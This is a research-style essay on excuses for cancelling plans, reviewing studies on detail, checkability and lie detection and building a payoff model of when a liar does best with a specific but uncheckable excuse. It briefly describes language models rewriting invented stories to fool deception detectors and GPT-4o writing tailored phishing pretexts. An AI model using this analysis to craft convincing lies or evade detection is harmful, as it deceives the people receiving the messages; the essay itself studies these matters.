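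The people declining simply said that they wanted to stay home and relax. This is an internal, controllable reason, the sort that attribution theory predicts people will hide. Yet inviters were not very bothered by it. According to The Conversation's *Are fears of saying no overblown*, they also said that one refusal would be unlikely to stop them from inviting the person again.

The studies leave open whether the reason matters, because Givi and Kirk kept it the same throughout and so could not tell whether a migraine would have caused even less offence. They also mostly studied small occasions, and the results may be different for turning down a wedding or cancelling at the last minute after saying yes. Givi warned that people who always decline may upset their friends or stop receiving invitations. West Virginia University's *Rather stay home than go out* (2024) reports that 77% of Givi's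 participants had accepted an invitation they did not want because they worried about the effects of saying no.

*Canceling plans with a friend* (Ward, 2023) describes a survey with similar findings, in which Sophia Caron, William Chopik and colleagues asked more than 1,100 people about cancelling plans. About half said that health or family reasons were the most appropriate, and about 40% considered work or other obligations appropriate. About a quarter mentioned an emergency or something unexpected coming up, similar to the excuse in the vague dinner message. More than half put a more rewarding social event or a romantic opportunity among the worst reasons. These answers fit the idea that people forgive what a friend could not help.

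Eighty percent of participants said that a cancellation would not affect the friendship but that they would be upset to learn the reason was a lie. This suggests that inventing a reason can cause a bigger problem than the cancellation itself, though people may be more tolerant of a polite fib from a real friend than they say in a survey.

### Low-stakes messages

A fabricated excuse helps only if it reduces the recipient's annoyance enough to justify the risk of being caught. People are often not very annoyed when someone cancels an ordinary dinner in good time. If "I'm worn out and need a night in" would only slightly disappoint Sam, inventing a migraine can help only slightly, while discovering the lie could upset Sam much more.

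The message can also be short. In the survey by Caron and colleagues, almost 60% of people wanted advance notice and preferred a quick call or text, and only 10% expected an apology. These preferences are almost the opposite of the standards the FLAKE-Bench judge applied.

This advice depends on the plan being low-stakes for the recipient, who may see it differently from the sender. Ward reports that people found it more upsetting when a best friend cancelled than when a casual acquaintance did. If Sam has spent the afternoon cooking, "I need a night in" is likely to hurt, and Sam has more reason to ask whether any other explanation is true.

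## Does detail make a claim more believable?

If Sam doubts the migraine, the sender may hope that the detail "since noon" makes it sound real. The most direct evidence that detail improves an explanation comes from research on how people take bad news. In 1994 the management researchers Debra Shapiro, Holly Buttner and Bruce Barry published three studies of what makes people judge an explanation adequate. They found that these judgments depended more on how specific the explanation was than on how sensitively someone delivered it.

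People can find an explanation adequate without believing it, or believe it without finding it adequate. Shaw and James report in *Curiosity as a moderator of explanation effects on counterproductive outcomes* that the three researchers measured adequacy by how satisfied people were with the explanation. Sam can be quite sure that "something came up" is true, since something usually has, and still find it unsatisfying. Satisfaction is closer to acceptance than to belief, and it has practical effects. Shaw and James cite two studies by Greenberg in which people stole less after a pay cut if they had received an adequate explanation for it. But none of this shows that extra detail made anyone believe an explanation.

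Shaw and James suggest that detail changes how much people blame whoever let them down. They draw on fairness theory, which holds that people resent a decision when they think the other person could and should have acted differently, and that they themselves would have been better off. A specific explanation can rule out one of these thoughts, while a vague one may leave them all open. "They've cancelled the 5:40 and the next train is at nine" implies that the sender could not have arrived in time. Adding "since noon" to the migraine excuse shows only that the sender had known about the problem for hours, which may lead Sam to ask why the message came at five.

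### Trivial details in court

Psychologists have tested whether irrelevant detail makes a witness more convincing to jurors. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988), people read conflicting eyewitness accounts from the two sides of a civil case in which a car had hit a pedestrian. How detailed one account was compared with the other affected how credible readers found the witnesses and how much negligence they assigned to each party.

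Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a 1989 experiment in which the same pair used a criminal case. College students read that a prosecution eyewitness had identified the defendant as the culprit and that a defence eyewitness had said it was someone else. The defence witness recalled the culprit dropping either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The added detail alone did not significantly affect the verdicts. But when the prosecution witness admitted that she could not remember the items, 47% of students voted guilty if the defence witness was vague, compared with 6% if she named the snacks.

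The students seem to have taken the detail about the snacks as a sign of a good memory, since they also thought the more detailed witness remembered the culprit's face better. Bell warns that this inference may be wrong. In a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, people who correctly identified a culprit were worse at remembering minor details of the scene.

This effect probably does little to make an excuse more believable. Sam doubts the sender's honesty, not their memory of the migraine, and normally has no vaguer account of the afternoon to compare with the excuse. The evidence that detail affects judgements of honesty is weaker. Bell reports that he and Jones tested the effect of minor details on these judgements in four studies, published in 1994, and found no significant effect in any of them. This doesn't prove that no effect exists, but it is some evidence that minor details don't make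 people seem more honest.

### Concrete wording

A claim can also become more concrete without gaining any information. The blog post *Dean on Concrete Language and Truth Claims* (2011) quotes the psychologist Jeremy Dean on an experiment by Hansen and Wänke, published in 2010, that compared sentences like these:

- "Hamburg is the European record holder concerning the number of bridges."
- "In Hamburg, one can count the highest number of bridges in Europe."

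People rated the second sentence as more true, although both make the same claim. Dean says this is because the second sentence gives the reader a simple picture of someone counting bridges, while the more abstract wording leaves room for interpretation.

By the same reasoning, "my head is pounding" might sound truer than "I am suffering from a severe headache". Unlike a starting time, this kind of concreteness gives Sam no extra fact that could turn out to be wrong. But most people have no idea how many bridges Hamburg has, and nobody gains much by lying about it, so they have little besides the wording to judge such a claim by. Sam knows the sender, and three cancellations since March will probably matter more than the wording.

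### Memories of real events

The brand of cola a witness names is very little evidence of who committed a crime, but in other circumstances detail is a sign of truth, because people who remember an event tend to describe it more fully than people who imagine one. Reality monitoring, the coding method mentioned in the first section, relies on this difference. Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022) note in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* that seven of its eight criteria are signs of truth. The eighth, mentions of the speaker's own thinking, is supposed to indicate lying but doesn't separate liars from truth tellers.

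In one set of interviews with students, true accounts averaged 38.06 details of perception, time and place, and false ones averaged 25.72. Some of the students had crossed a campus to a bus stop to look for a girl called Michelle, using a photo, and had taken notes on the buses. Others only claimed to have done this. An interviewer asked everyone to describe the task in as much detail as possible. One student described asking for directions, then asking the three people at the stop, in Dutch, whether their name was Michelle. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the averages, which are based on trained coders' counts from 72 of the transcripts.

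Researchers often express such a gap as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. The standard deviations here were 15.36 and 9.66, which combine to about 12.8:

d = (38.06 − 25.72) / 12.8 ≈ 0.96

If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, a true account picked at random would contain more detail than a false one about three-quarters of the time.

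The gap between true and invented accounts can be much smaller. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 505 written stories about personal events. Some writers described something that had happened to them in the past six months, while others made up a story to fit a short summary of somebody else's event. The remembered stories averaged 311 words and the invented ones 275 (d = 0.37). Length is only a rough measure of detail, and the summary may have helped the inventors by giving them some real material to build on.

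People who fake a migraine have often had a real one, so they can describe the pain and the darkened room from memory and lie only about the date. A text message also leaves little room for true and false accounts to differ, since someone with a real migraine may well type only four words.

Lies are sometimes longer than true statements. Participants in *Truth or lie* wrote more when they were telling the truth, but an earlier study found longer lies when people had to persuade a partner of an opinion that nobody could verify. The liars may have used the extra words to argue their case. A sender who feels guilty about cancelling may do the same.

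### When a longer story seems likelier

Adding a detail to a claim can make it seem more probable while making it less probable. Judging the detailed claim more probable breaks the conjunction rule, which says that the probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one alone (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*).

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example concerns Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well each description matches their picture of Linda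 instead of working out probabilities.

Some of these people may have understood "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer was reasonable. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* discusses a test that avoids this problem by showing each statement to a different group. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates. People make the error less often when asked for numbers, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers.

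Each detail added to the migraine excuse makes it true of fewer people. Suppose 1,000 people cancel dinner with a friend tonight, and 50 of them have a migraine. Of those 50, 20 have had it since about noon. Of those 20, two have a doctor who told them to stay out of sunlight, as in one of the FLAKE-Bench excuses.

| Claim | People it is true of | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I have a migraine | 50 | 5% |
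| I've had a migraine since noon | 20 | 2% |
| I've had a migraine since noon and my doctor told me to avoid sunlight | 2 | 0.2% |

Sam may still find the last claim the most convincing, because avoiding light is just what people with migraines do.

The conjunction rule doesn't mean that Sam should trust the longer message less. Few people have a migraine that started at noon, but few people say that they do, either. Sam needs to know how many of the people who send such a message are telling the truth, and that depends on how often liars include the same detail. Suppose 100 people text a friend that they have a migraine, and 80 of them really do. Half of the honest senders, 40 people, mention when it started. The value of that detail then depends on the 20 liars:

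| Liars who mention a starting time | Messages with a time that are true | Messages without a time that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 40 of 45 (89%) | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| 10 of 20 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| 20 of 20 | 40 of 60 (67%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |

If few liars mention when the migraine started, Sam is right to find that detail reassuring. If liars mention it as often as honest people do, it is not evidence of honesty. If every liar uses a chatbot that adds it, a bare "migraine, sorry" becomes the more trustworthy message. Sam cannot see how often liars and honest people include the detail, and may keep trusting it long after it has stopped being useful evidence.

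### Judging only by detail

In experiments so far, liars have mostly given less detail than honest people. Verschuere and colleagues used this to improve people's ability to spot lies. In two of their nine studies, a total of 338 people read statements in which students accounted for their last 15 minutes on campus. Half of the students had really been going about their business, and the other half were covering up a staged exam theft they had just taken part in.

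Some readers rated how truthful each statement was, using any clues they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, and the researchers told them nothing about lying. This second method is the detailedness heuristic. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average ratings were:

| What readers rated | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 27 | 25 |
| Detail | 37 | 15 |

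The researchers then averaged the ratings for each statement and classified it as true if the average was above a cut-off, which they took from one study and applied to the other. They classified 65% and 67% of the statements correctly using ratings of detail, compared with 50% and 52% using ratings of truthfulness. Ratings of checkability gave the best results, at 69% and 70%.

The method also worked face to face. Four interviewers questioned 44 people and judged an account true if they rated its detail at least six out of ten. They were right 79% of the time, though they did better with the honest people (91%) than with the liars (67%).

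The ratings of truthfulness suggest that detail did little to persuade readers. Readers who judged truthfulness directly scored true and false statements almost the same, even though the true statements struck readers as far more detailed. They must have given detail little weight or let other clues cancel it out. Verschuere and colleagues cite another study in which people rated statements on 11 different clues before giving a verdict. Those people correctly noticed that the true statements were more detailed, but their verdicts were still no better than chance. A friend reading a text in the ordinary way judges it much as these people did, so added detail may help an excuse less than the accuracy of the heuristic implies.

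Later work has found smaller effects. When Kleinberg and colleagues had people rate the detail in the 505 personal stories, the true ones scored higher by only d = 0.30, compared with 0.97 in one of the original studies. With a difference of 0.30, a reader would rate a true story as more detailed than an invented one about 58% of the time. The effect was similar, at 0.36, when a language model had rewritten the invented stories to fool a computer program. It disappeared when the model rewrote them to seem detailed to human readers (a later section describes this experiment).

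Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated two of the original studies with 549 new participants. They tested whether people detect lies better by judging detail alone or by also judging three other clues, such as whether the speaker admits to forgetting things. People who judged only detail and had an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict were right 67% of the time, against 64.2% for those using all four clues. The original gap was about seven percentage points. Without an explicit rule, people who judged only detail were right 62.4% of the time, slightly less often than those using all four clues. All these groups beat the usual 54%, so the replication weakens the case for ignoring other clues more than the case for using detail.

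The heuristic also depends on the kind of statement. Verschuere and colleagues limit their claim to accounts of past events by people who, if honest, would be able and willing to be specific. Many honest excuses don't meet these conditions. Someone with an embarrassing stomach problem has good reason to write "not feeling well", and someone who is exhausted has no event to describe.

Vrij and colleagues argue that investigators should not judge a story by its total amount of detail, because a liar who knows about the method can add more. They prefer to look for complications, which are small things that went wrong or made the story messier, such as missing a friend at first because he was waiting at another entrance. Liars mention fewer complications than honest people do, even after being told that complications make a story look true.

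### Details that do not fit

A detail helps only if it fits what the recipient already knows. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with phishing emails, fake messages meant to get the reader to open a harmful link. These emails resemble fabricated excuses because they usually contain a pretext, an invented story that gives the reader a reason to act.

The researchers asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs and had GPT-4o write each of them eight emails. The least detailed emails mentioned only the person's employer. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker and a project they shared. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100, and the average rose from 56.6 for the least detailed emails to 64.3 for the most detailed. They said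 they would open the link in 32% of the least detailed emails and 43% of the most detailed. Adding just a name and job title made no clear difference.

Participants also explained what made their highest- and lowest-rated emails convincing or unconvincing. Of 329 comments about personal details, 220 were positive and 109 negative. One person had received an email about lesson plans but did not use them, and another noticed a reference to an events coordination team that their workplace didn't have. Some of the negative comments were complaints that an email was too vague, so not all of them count against adding detail.

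Everyone in the study knew all the emails were fake, so the ratings show how good each fake looked, not whether it would have fooled anyone. The emails also gave details about the reader's own job, where mistakes are easy to spot. Sam knows less about the sender's afternoon than about Sam's own, so Sam would miss some errors of the kind these participants caught.

The mistakes arose because GPT-4o had only a few facts from each participant and made up the rest of the story. The same can happen with excuses, since a model asked to get someone out of dinner usually has even less information. If no train leaves for Brighton at 5:40, the vague message would have been safer than the one that mentions the train.

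### Details nobody asked for

People may not welcome a detail even when it is accurate. Shaw and James promised undergraduates two points of extra course credit for taking part in an experiment, then told them they would get only one. The experimenter explained the change either at length or with few details, and either in person or on paper. The cut was not real, so even the fullest explanation was a fabricated excuse, and all the students later learned they would receive both points. The researchers measured how angry and anxious the students were, how well they worked, and whether they took expensive-looking pens that the experimenter had asked them to leave behind.

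Shaw and James counted an explanation as better if it was more specific or given in person. Better explanations improved reactions more among students who had scored high on a curiosity questionnaire, but unexpectedly made reactions worse among the least curious. Detail may not be the whole reason, since delivery in person also counted, but the result fits the idea that detail helps people who want to know why something happened and can irritate those who don't.

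Unrequested detail may also look rehearsed. Sam is unlikely to notice "since noon", but a text that also gives the doctor's advice, the brand of painkiller and whether the curtains are drawn might make Sam wonder why a casual dinner needed so much evidence. Levesque's finding that unneeded excuses fail to make a good impression is consistent with this, although he tested whether to give a reason at all, not how long it should be. If Sam wants to know more, Sam can ask, and the sender can then answer that question.

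## Why do liars prefer details that cannot be checked?

Each detail in a false account that can be checked is a way for the liar to be caught. Someone who is told "they've cancelled the 5:40 to Brighton" can look up the train, whereas "something came up" gives them nothing to check. People who lie to the police or an insurer run the same risk with more at stake, and most research on how liars choose their details uses situations like those.

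### The liar's dilemma

The psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher based a lie-detection method, the verifiability approach, on what Nahari calls the liar's dilemma. Liars want to include plenty of detail because they think it makes a story sound honest, but they know someone may check what they say, so they also want to leave out anything that could expose them. Details that nobody can check seem to let them do both. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* (Nahari and Nisin, 2019) describes this as a strategy that liars choose.

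*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented example in which a suspect says they lit a Marlboro Light in the park, dropped it on the wet grass when a rabbit startled them, and swore because it was the last one in the packet. The account is vivid, but an investigator could confirm none of it. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary with one who says she was on the number 25 bus. Other passengers might remember whether the second suspect was on the bus.

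Liars face the dilemma as long as they think detail makes them seem honest, even though it may do little to help, as the previous section explained.

Liars can also avoid the dilemma by saying less. According to Vrij and colleagues, they do so because a short story gives investigators fewer leads and is easier to repeat without contradictions. It also lets the liar concentrate on looking honest and watching how the interviewer reacts.

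Liars are reluctant to give even true details. In one experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, everyone carried out the same mission, and the researchers told some people to lie about why they had done it. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so the liars could answer truthfully, but they still gave fewer details than the honest participants. In another, liars had to leave out one part of a mission and tell the truth about the rest, and they gave fewer details even about the rest. Someone who cancels dinner with a false reason may be similarly brief about the true parts of their evening.

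### What counts as checkable

Analysts who use the verifiability approach first pick out the same kinds of detail as in reality monitoring, then label each one as checkable or uncheckable. According to Vrij and colleagues, an activity is checkable if the speaker:

- did it with a named person
- did it in front of a named person
- did it where a security camera or a photo captured it
- left a digital trace, such as a phone call, or a physical one, such as a receipt

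Verschuere and colleagues illustrate the coding with part of a statement by a student who bought lunch on campus. He said he had chosen a tempeh sandwich and that the person at the counter had told him it would take five minutes. He didn't name that person, but an investigator could trace them from the time and place, so they counted as a witness. His remark that he had felt a bit overwhelmed did not count as a detail.

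*Meta-Research Perspectives on Verbal Lie Detection* (Nahari, 2023) reports that researchers disagree about whether an unnamed friend counts as a possible witness. Some count the friend because an investigator could ask for the name, while others do not because the speaker withheld the name. Nahari and Nisin suggest treating checkability as a matter of degree. A named person is easiest to trace, "my uncle" is a little harder, and "someone I know" is harder still. They expect liars who do mention a witness to prefer the vaguer descriptions.

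Nahari and Nisin also point out that nobody can check a sight or sound without knowing when and where it occurred. For example, a listener can't check the claim "There was shouting outside" until the speaker names the street and the hour. Vrij and colleagues report early evidence that times and places make up a larger share of the details in true accounts than in false ones.

These rules assume an investigator who can obtain camera footage and phone records, which Sam can't. If the sender says they rang the doctor about their migraine, the call would count as checkable under the rules, even though Sam can't look it up. The research therefore shows how people choose details for someone who can check them, so it is a better guide to excuses given to an insurer than to a friend.

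### Liars leave out checkable details

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher published their first two studies of the approach in 2014. In one, some participants wrote an entirely true statement and others an entirely false one. Brennen and Magnussen report that the liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth tellers, but about as many uncheckable ones.

The other study used a staged exam theft like the one in the previous section. Some participants were first warned that the interviewer would look for details to check. In this group, honest participants gave an average of 17.86 checkable details and liars gave 7.04, a large difference (d = 1.14).

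*The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 comparisons involving 1,532 people and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, with an effect size of g = 0.42. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer, 2021) pooled 28 comparisons and put the difference at d = 0.49. With a difference of this size, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 62 to 64% of the time.

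Neither team found that liars gave more uncheckable details. This contradicts the simple picture of a liar who swaps the bus for the kitchen and then describes the kitchen at length. Verschuere and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the exam theft study, including the warning, with 72 people in Amsterdam:

| Average number of details | Truth tellers | Liars |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 7.18 | 3.76 |
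| Uncheckable | 17.63 | 13.79 |
| All | 24.82 | 17.56 |

The liars gave about half as many checkable details as the truth tellers, but only about a fifth fewer uncheckable ones. As a result, uncheckable details made up 79% of the liars' details and 71% of the truth tellers'. If liars prefer uncheckable details, they show it mainly by leaving out checkable ones. The difference between these shares was not reliable in this small study, but both pooled analyses found that checkable details made up a larger share of true statements (an effect size of 0.49 in each).

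Researchers disagree about whether the approach ever predicted that liars give more uncheckable details. Nahari says it predicts only that a smaller share of their details can be checked, and that people who test it by counting uncheckable details have misunderstood it. But Verschuere and colleagues quote a passage from one of the 2014 papers that predicts more uncheckable details, and Nahari and Nisin wrote in 2019 that liars "inflate" their accounts with false details that nobody can verify.

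Nahari suggested to Verschuere and colleagues that liars might give more uncheckable details than checkable ones, even if they don't give more uncheckable details than truth tellers do. Both liars and truth tellers gave more uncheckable details, probably because a detail has to meet stricter conditions to count as checkable. Honest people say many things that nobody can confirm, so Sam would be wrong to treat a migraine as suspicious just because it leaves no evidence.

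### Doubts about the evidence

Brennen and Magnussen think it is too early to use the approach in criminal investigations. They note that most of the studies were too small, that its inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody had shown that it works in the field. According to Verschuere and colleagues, an earlier review found 13 published reports on the approach, and at least one of its three inventors co-wrote each. The results ranged from no difference in a study of faked post-traumatic stress disorder (d = −0.03) to a very large one in a study of insurance claims (d = 1.22).

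The Amsterdam study was designed to address some of these problems. The researchers published their plan and coding rules before collecting any data, and Nahari advised them on the coding. The difference in checkable details was d = 0.50, less than half the original. Part of the drop may be because the Amsterdam participants had only 15 minutes of activity to describe, while those in the original study had 30. But first studies often overestimate an effect, and Verschuere and colleagues note that large replication projects typically find effects about half as big.

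Only 46% of the participants in Amsterdam thought the interviewer was likely to check their details. Liars who expect no check have little reason to avoid checkable details, so experiments like this may underestimate how much liars avoid them when the threat of a check is real. Among the 33 people who expected a check, the difference was somewhat larger (d = 0.64), but the group was too small to draw a conclusion from.

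Another criticism is that analysts may not need to separate checkable details from uncheckable ones. Counting all the details distinguished liars from truth tellers better than counting only the checkable ones, both in Amsterdam (0.80 against 0.50) and in the original study (1.56 against 1.14). Nahari objects that the total is easy to fake. When researchers told people that detail makes an account credible and encouraged them to include it, the total no longer distinguished true accounts from false ones. A language model can add detail even more easily, as a later section discusses.

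It is also uncertain how far the results apply to excuses for cancelling dinner. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer found a much larger difference when the statement was a suspect's alibi, and a smaller one when people had an incentive to seem credible. Most people who make up an excuse have that incentive and few need an alibi, so the difference may be smaller for everyday excuses.

### Asking for details that can be checked

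Interviewers can widen the gap in checkable details between honest people and liars by using an information protocol. They tell the speaker that the account may be checked and ask for details that would let them check it. This request helps honest people more than liars. An honest person may not have realised that a receipt or a friend's surname matters, and can easily add it. A liar has no receipt for something they didn't buy, and if they name a false witness, the interviewer can call that person. Vrij and colleagues report that the difference in checkable details is g = 0.80 when interviewers use the protocol, compared with 0.42 across all the studies.

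Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, tested the protocol on something close to an ordinary excuse. They asked 410 people in Italy to email their doctor requesting a sick-leave certificate for COVID. Half had had the disease and described their own illness, while the other half said they had never had it and invented their symptoms. About half of each group first read a warning that someone might check their details.

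The table gives the average number of details in each group's emails, with the uncheckable ones worked out by subtracting the checkable details from the total:

| Who wrote the email | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no warning | 4.66 | 14.36 |
| Honest, warned | 10.96 | 14.37 |
| Inventing, no warning | 2.37 | 6.69 |
| Inventing, warned | 2.32 | 12.62 |

Honest people who read the warning gave more than twice as many checkable details as those who did not, and the same number of uncheckable ones. Liars who read it also wrote more than those who did not, but all the extra detail was uncheckable. The liar's dilemma predicts this for people who feel pressure to say more but have nothing safe to add. Even so, the warned liars gave fewer uncheckable details than the honest writers.

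These people had no real sick leave to gain, and the researchers did not check whether any of the details were true. Honest people with COVID also have unusually good checkable details to report, such as a test date or a period of isolation. Ribatti and colleagues say that earlier studies of faked symptoms, which mostly concerned more general complaints, did not find the number of checkable details to be a good sign of honesty. In one of them, people faking symptoms responded to the warning by inventing checkable details, and their statements were longer than the honest ones. A migraine is more like those complaints than like COVID, so the protocol might not work as well for it.

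Sam could get a similar effect by asking "Oh no, which train?", but the question works as a request for evidence only if the sender thinks Sam might look the train up. Few people would tell a friend they plan to check.

### Being hard to check and being believed

All of this concerns what liars say. A detail that protects a liar from exposure might not make the account more convincing to the listener, and might even make it less convincing.

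Research on alibis suggests that listeners value support they can see. In 2004 the psychologists Elizabeth Olson and Gary Wells proposed ranking alibis by how hard their supporting evidence would be to fake. They ranked a security video above a cash receipt, which could have come from anyone, and a stranger's word above that of a relative, who has a motive to lie. Students playing detectives generally found alibis with stronger support more believable. In another 2004 study, by Scott Culhane and Harmon Hosch, mock jurors found a neighbour a more persuasive alibi witness than the defendant's girlfriend.

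By this standard, the migraine excuse is as weak as "I was at home alone", because it has no support and anyone could make it up in a few seconds. But detectives and jurors have a duty to look for support, whereas Sam starts with a truth bias and may never think about it. The students and jurors were also judging evidence that someone had already produced, while the train message only mentions a fact that Sam could look up. A photo of the departure board would be closer to the evidence in an alibi study.

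The experiments by Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, described in the previous section, are closer to ordinary reading. Ratings of checkability distinguished true statements from false ones, but readers' judgments of truthfulness did not. Checkability therefore seems to have influenced those judgments as little as detail did.

So there is no good evidence that people believe a claim more because they can't check it. When they look for evidence to support the claim, they probably believe it less. The liar benefits because the lie is less likely to be exposed. If Sam believes the migraine excuse, that is probably because migraines are common and the sender is usually honest, and the belief then lasts because nothing contradicts it.

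A checkable excuse may be more believable at first, because Sam might reason that nobody would invent a train cancellation that takes a minute to look up. A liar can exploit that reasoning until someone checks. Whether the extra credibility is worth the risk depends on how likely that is (see the next section).

### Why everyday excuses go unchecked

Most excuses never face a check, for one or more of three reasons. Each can stop applying, sometimes after the sender has forgotten the message:

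| Why nobody checks | Example | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| No trace exists | "I have a migraine" | Someone posts a photo of the sender at a bar |
| The recipient has no access to the trace | "My manager needs me to stay late" | The recipient meets one of the sender's colleagues |
| Checking would be rude | "My grandmother has died" | The recipient asks where to send flowers |

The migraine has two of these protections, because asking for proof of it would also be rude. Extra detail can remove the first. Ribatti and colleagues note that fever and tiredness are hard to verify, but that the appointments, tests and medicines that go with them leave records. The migraine alone gave no one a record to check, but the FLAKE-Bench message also mentions a doctor's advice to avoid sunlight, which would leave one. This hardly matters with Sam, who can't see medical records, but it matters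 more with an employer who can ask for a note from that doctor.

### The social cost of checking

Politeness protects an excuse only from checks that the sender would notice. Sam can catch a lie about the 5:40 train by quietly looking it up, but can't ask for a doctor's note in secret. A death in the family is among the easier excuses to check quietly, because families publish death notices and friends often know each other's relatives. It still feels like the safest excuse because nobody would openly question it. As with the sick grandmother in FLAKE-Bench, a kind offer can also expose the lie, since a friend who offers to come to the funeral needs a date and a place.

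Researchers do not seem to have measured the social consequences of questioning a friend's illness or bereavement. The closest evidence is the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, in which few readers called even a stranger's statement a lie. Asking a friend to prove a migraine also implies an accusation, and if the migraine is real, the friend is accused while in pain. Doubting a bereavement would presumably be worse. Many people would probably rather accept several false excuses of this kind than challenge one that is true, but this is a guess.

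False claims of illness are common enough that some suspicion would be reasonable. Ribatti and colleagues cite research in which 34% of people admitted faking symptoms, often minor ones such as headaches or fevers. In another study they cite, 14% admitted pretending to have COVID, mainly to stay home or get sick leave, and 28% said they knew someone who had. But these are figures for people who have ever done it, not for the share of sick messages that are false. Someone who faked a headache once may have had dozens of real ones, so a friend who questioned every headache could easily insult more honest people than liars.

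Employers can make a request for proof seem less accusatory by requiring a certificate from everyone who is off sick. Friends have no such rule, so if Sam asks for proof, the sender will know that Sam doubts them.

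## When does a specific, uncheckable excuse beat the alternatives?

A liar who says "migraine" instead of "cancelled train" may lose some credibility but is less likely to be caught. A small model can show when the lower risk is worth the lost credibility. The model and its numbers were invented for this report, so they illustrate which quantities matter but are not evidence of how real friends behave.

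### What Sam should believe

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence. For an excuse, it says:

odds of truth after the message = odds before × P(message given true) / P(message given false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often people with a genuine reason send a message with how often liars send it. Suppose three in four people who cancel on Sam have a genuine reason, so the odds before any message are 3 to 1. The rest would simply rather stay in. Suppose also that the two groups choose among the three dinner messages like this:

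| Message | Honest senders who choose it | Liars who choose it | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of a genuine reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Migraine | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Train | 30% | 10% | 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The train message is the most convincing because few liars risk sending it. The vague message makes Sam more doubtful than before, because liars in this example send it twice as often as honest people do.

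### What a liar stands to gain

The sender's expected payoff is A(1 − q) − qF, where A is the chance that Sam accepts the excuse if nothing exposes it, q is the chance of exposure, and F is the loss from exposure. An accepted excuse is worth 1, so F = 2 means that exposure hurts the sender twice as much as acceptance helps.

For simplicity, let Sam accept each excuse as often as it is likely to be true. A false migraine comes to light 2% of the time, perhaps through a photo, and a false train 30% of the time. The payoffs for a liar are then:

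| Message | A | q | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 × 1 − 0 × 2 | 0.60 |
| Migraine | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.80 × 0.98 − 0.02 × 2 | 0.744 |
| Train | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.70 − 0.30 × 2 | 0.03 |

With these numbers, the FLAKE-Bench idea holds, and the specific, uncheckable excuse works best. The message about the train is the most believable, but it is by far the worst choice for a liar.

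### When the vague message wins

The migraine's lead over the vague message is only 0.144, and fairly small changes can remove it:

- **Exposure.** The vague message wins once the chance of exposing the migraine passes about 7%. At 10%, which might be realistic for a flatmate, the migraine is worth only 0.52.
- **Cost.** With the chance of exposure still at 2%, the vague message wins if F is above 9.2. A lie to an employer who might dismiss the sender could cost that much.
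- **Acceptance.** The migraine has to raise acceptance from 60% to more than 65% to be worth the risk. The evidence that detail persuades people is mixed, so this is the least certain number in the model.
- **Stakes.** If Sam would accept "something came up" more than 74% of the time, as many friends would for a casual plan, the vague message wins.

Sam's trust in the sender matters too. The next table changes only the share of the sender's cancellations that Sam expects to be genuine:

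| Genuine cancellations Sam expects | Vague | Migraine | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

A sender whom Sam trusts almost completely gains nothing by claiming a migraine, because Sam would accept the vague message anyway. The migraine excuse helps most when Sam has doubts, but doubts also make Sam more likely to look for evidence. If that raises the chance of exposure to 10%, the excuse's payoff in the top row falls from 0.52 to 0.31, just below the vague message's payoff.

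### What an honest sender should do

An honest sender has almost no risk of exposure, so the payoffs are close to the acceptance rates of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. If the 5:40 really is cancelled, the sender should say so. Even if a faulty app made a true train excuse look false 1% of the time, its payoff would still be 0.87.

Someone with a real migraine can't honestly blame a cancelled train instead, but they may be able to add a checkable detail, such as "Priya drove me home from work at two". They may also prefer to keep their health private and accept a little more doubt.

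The best message therefore depends on whether the reason is true, which a language model usually can't verify. A model that always writes uncheckable excuses helps users who are lying but gives honest users a weaker message than they could have sent.

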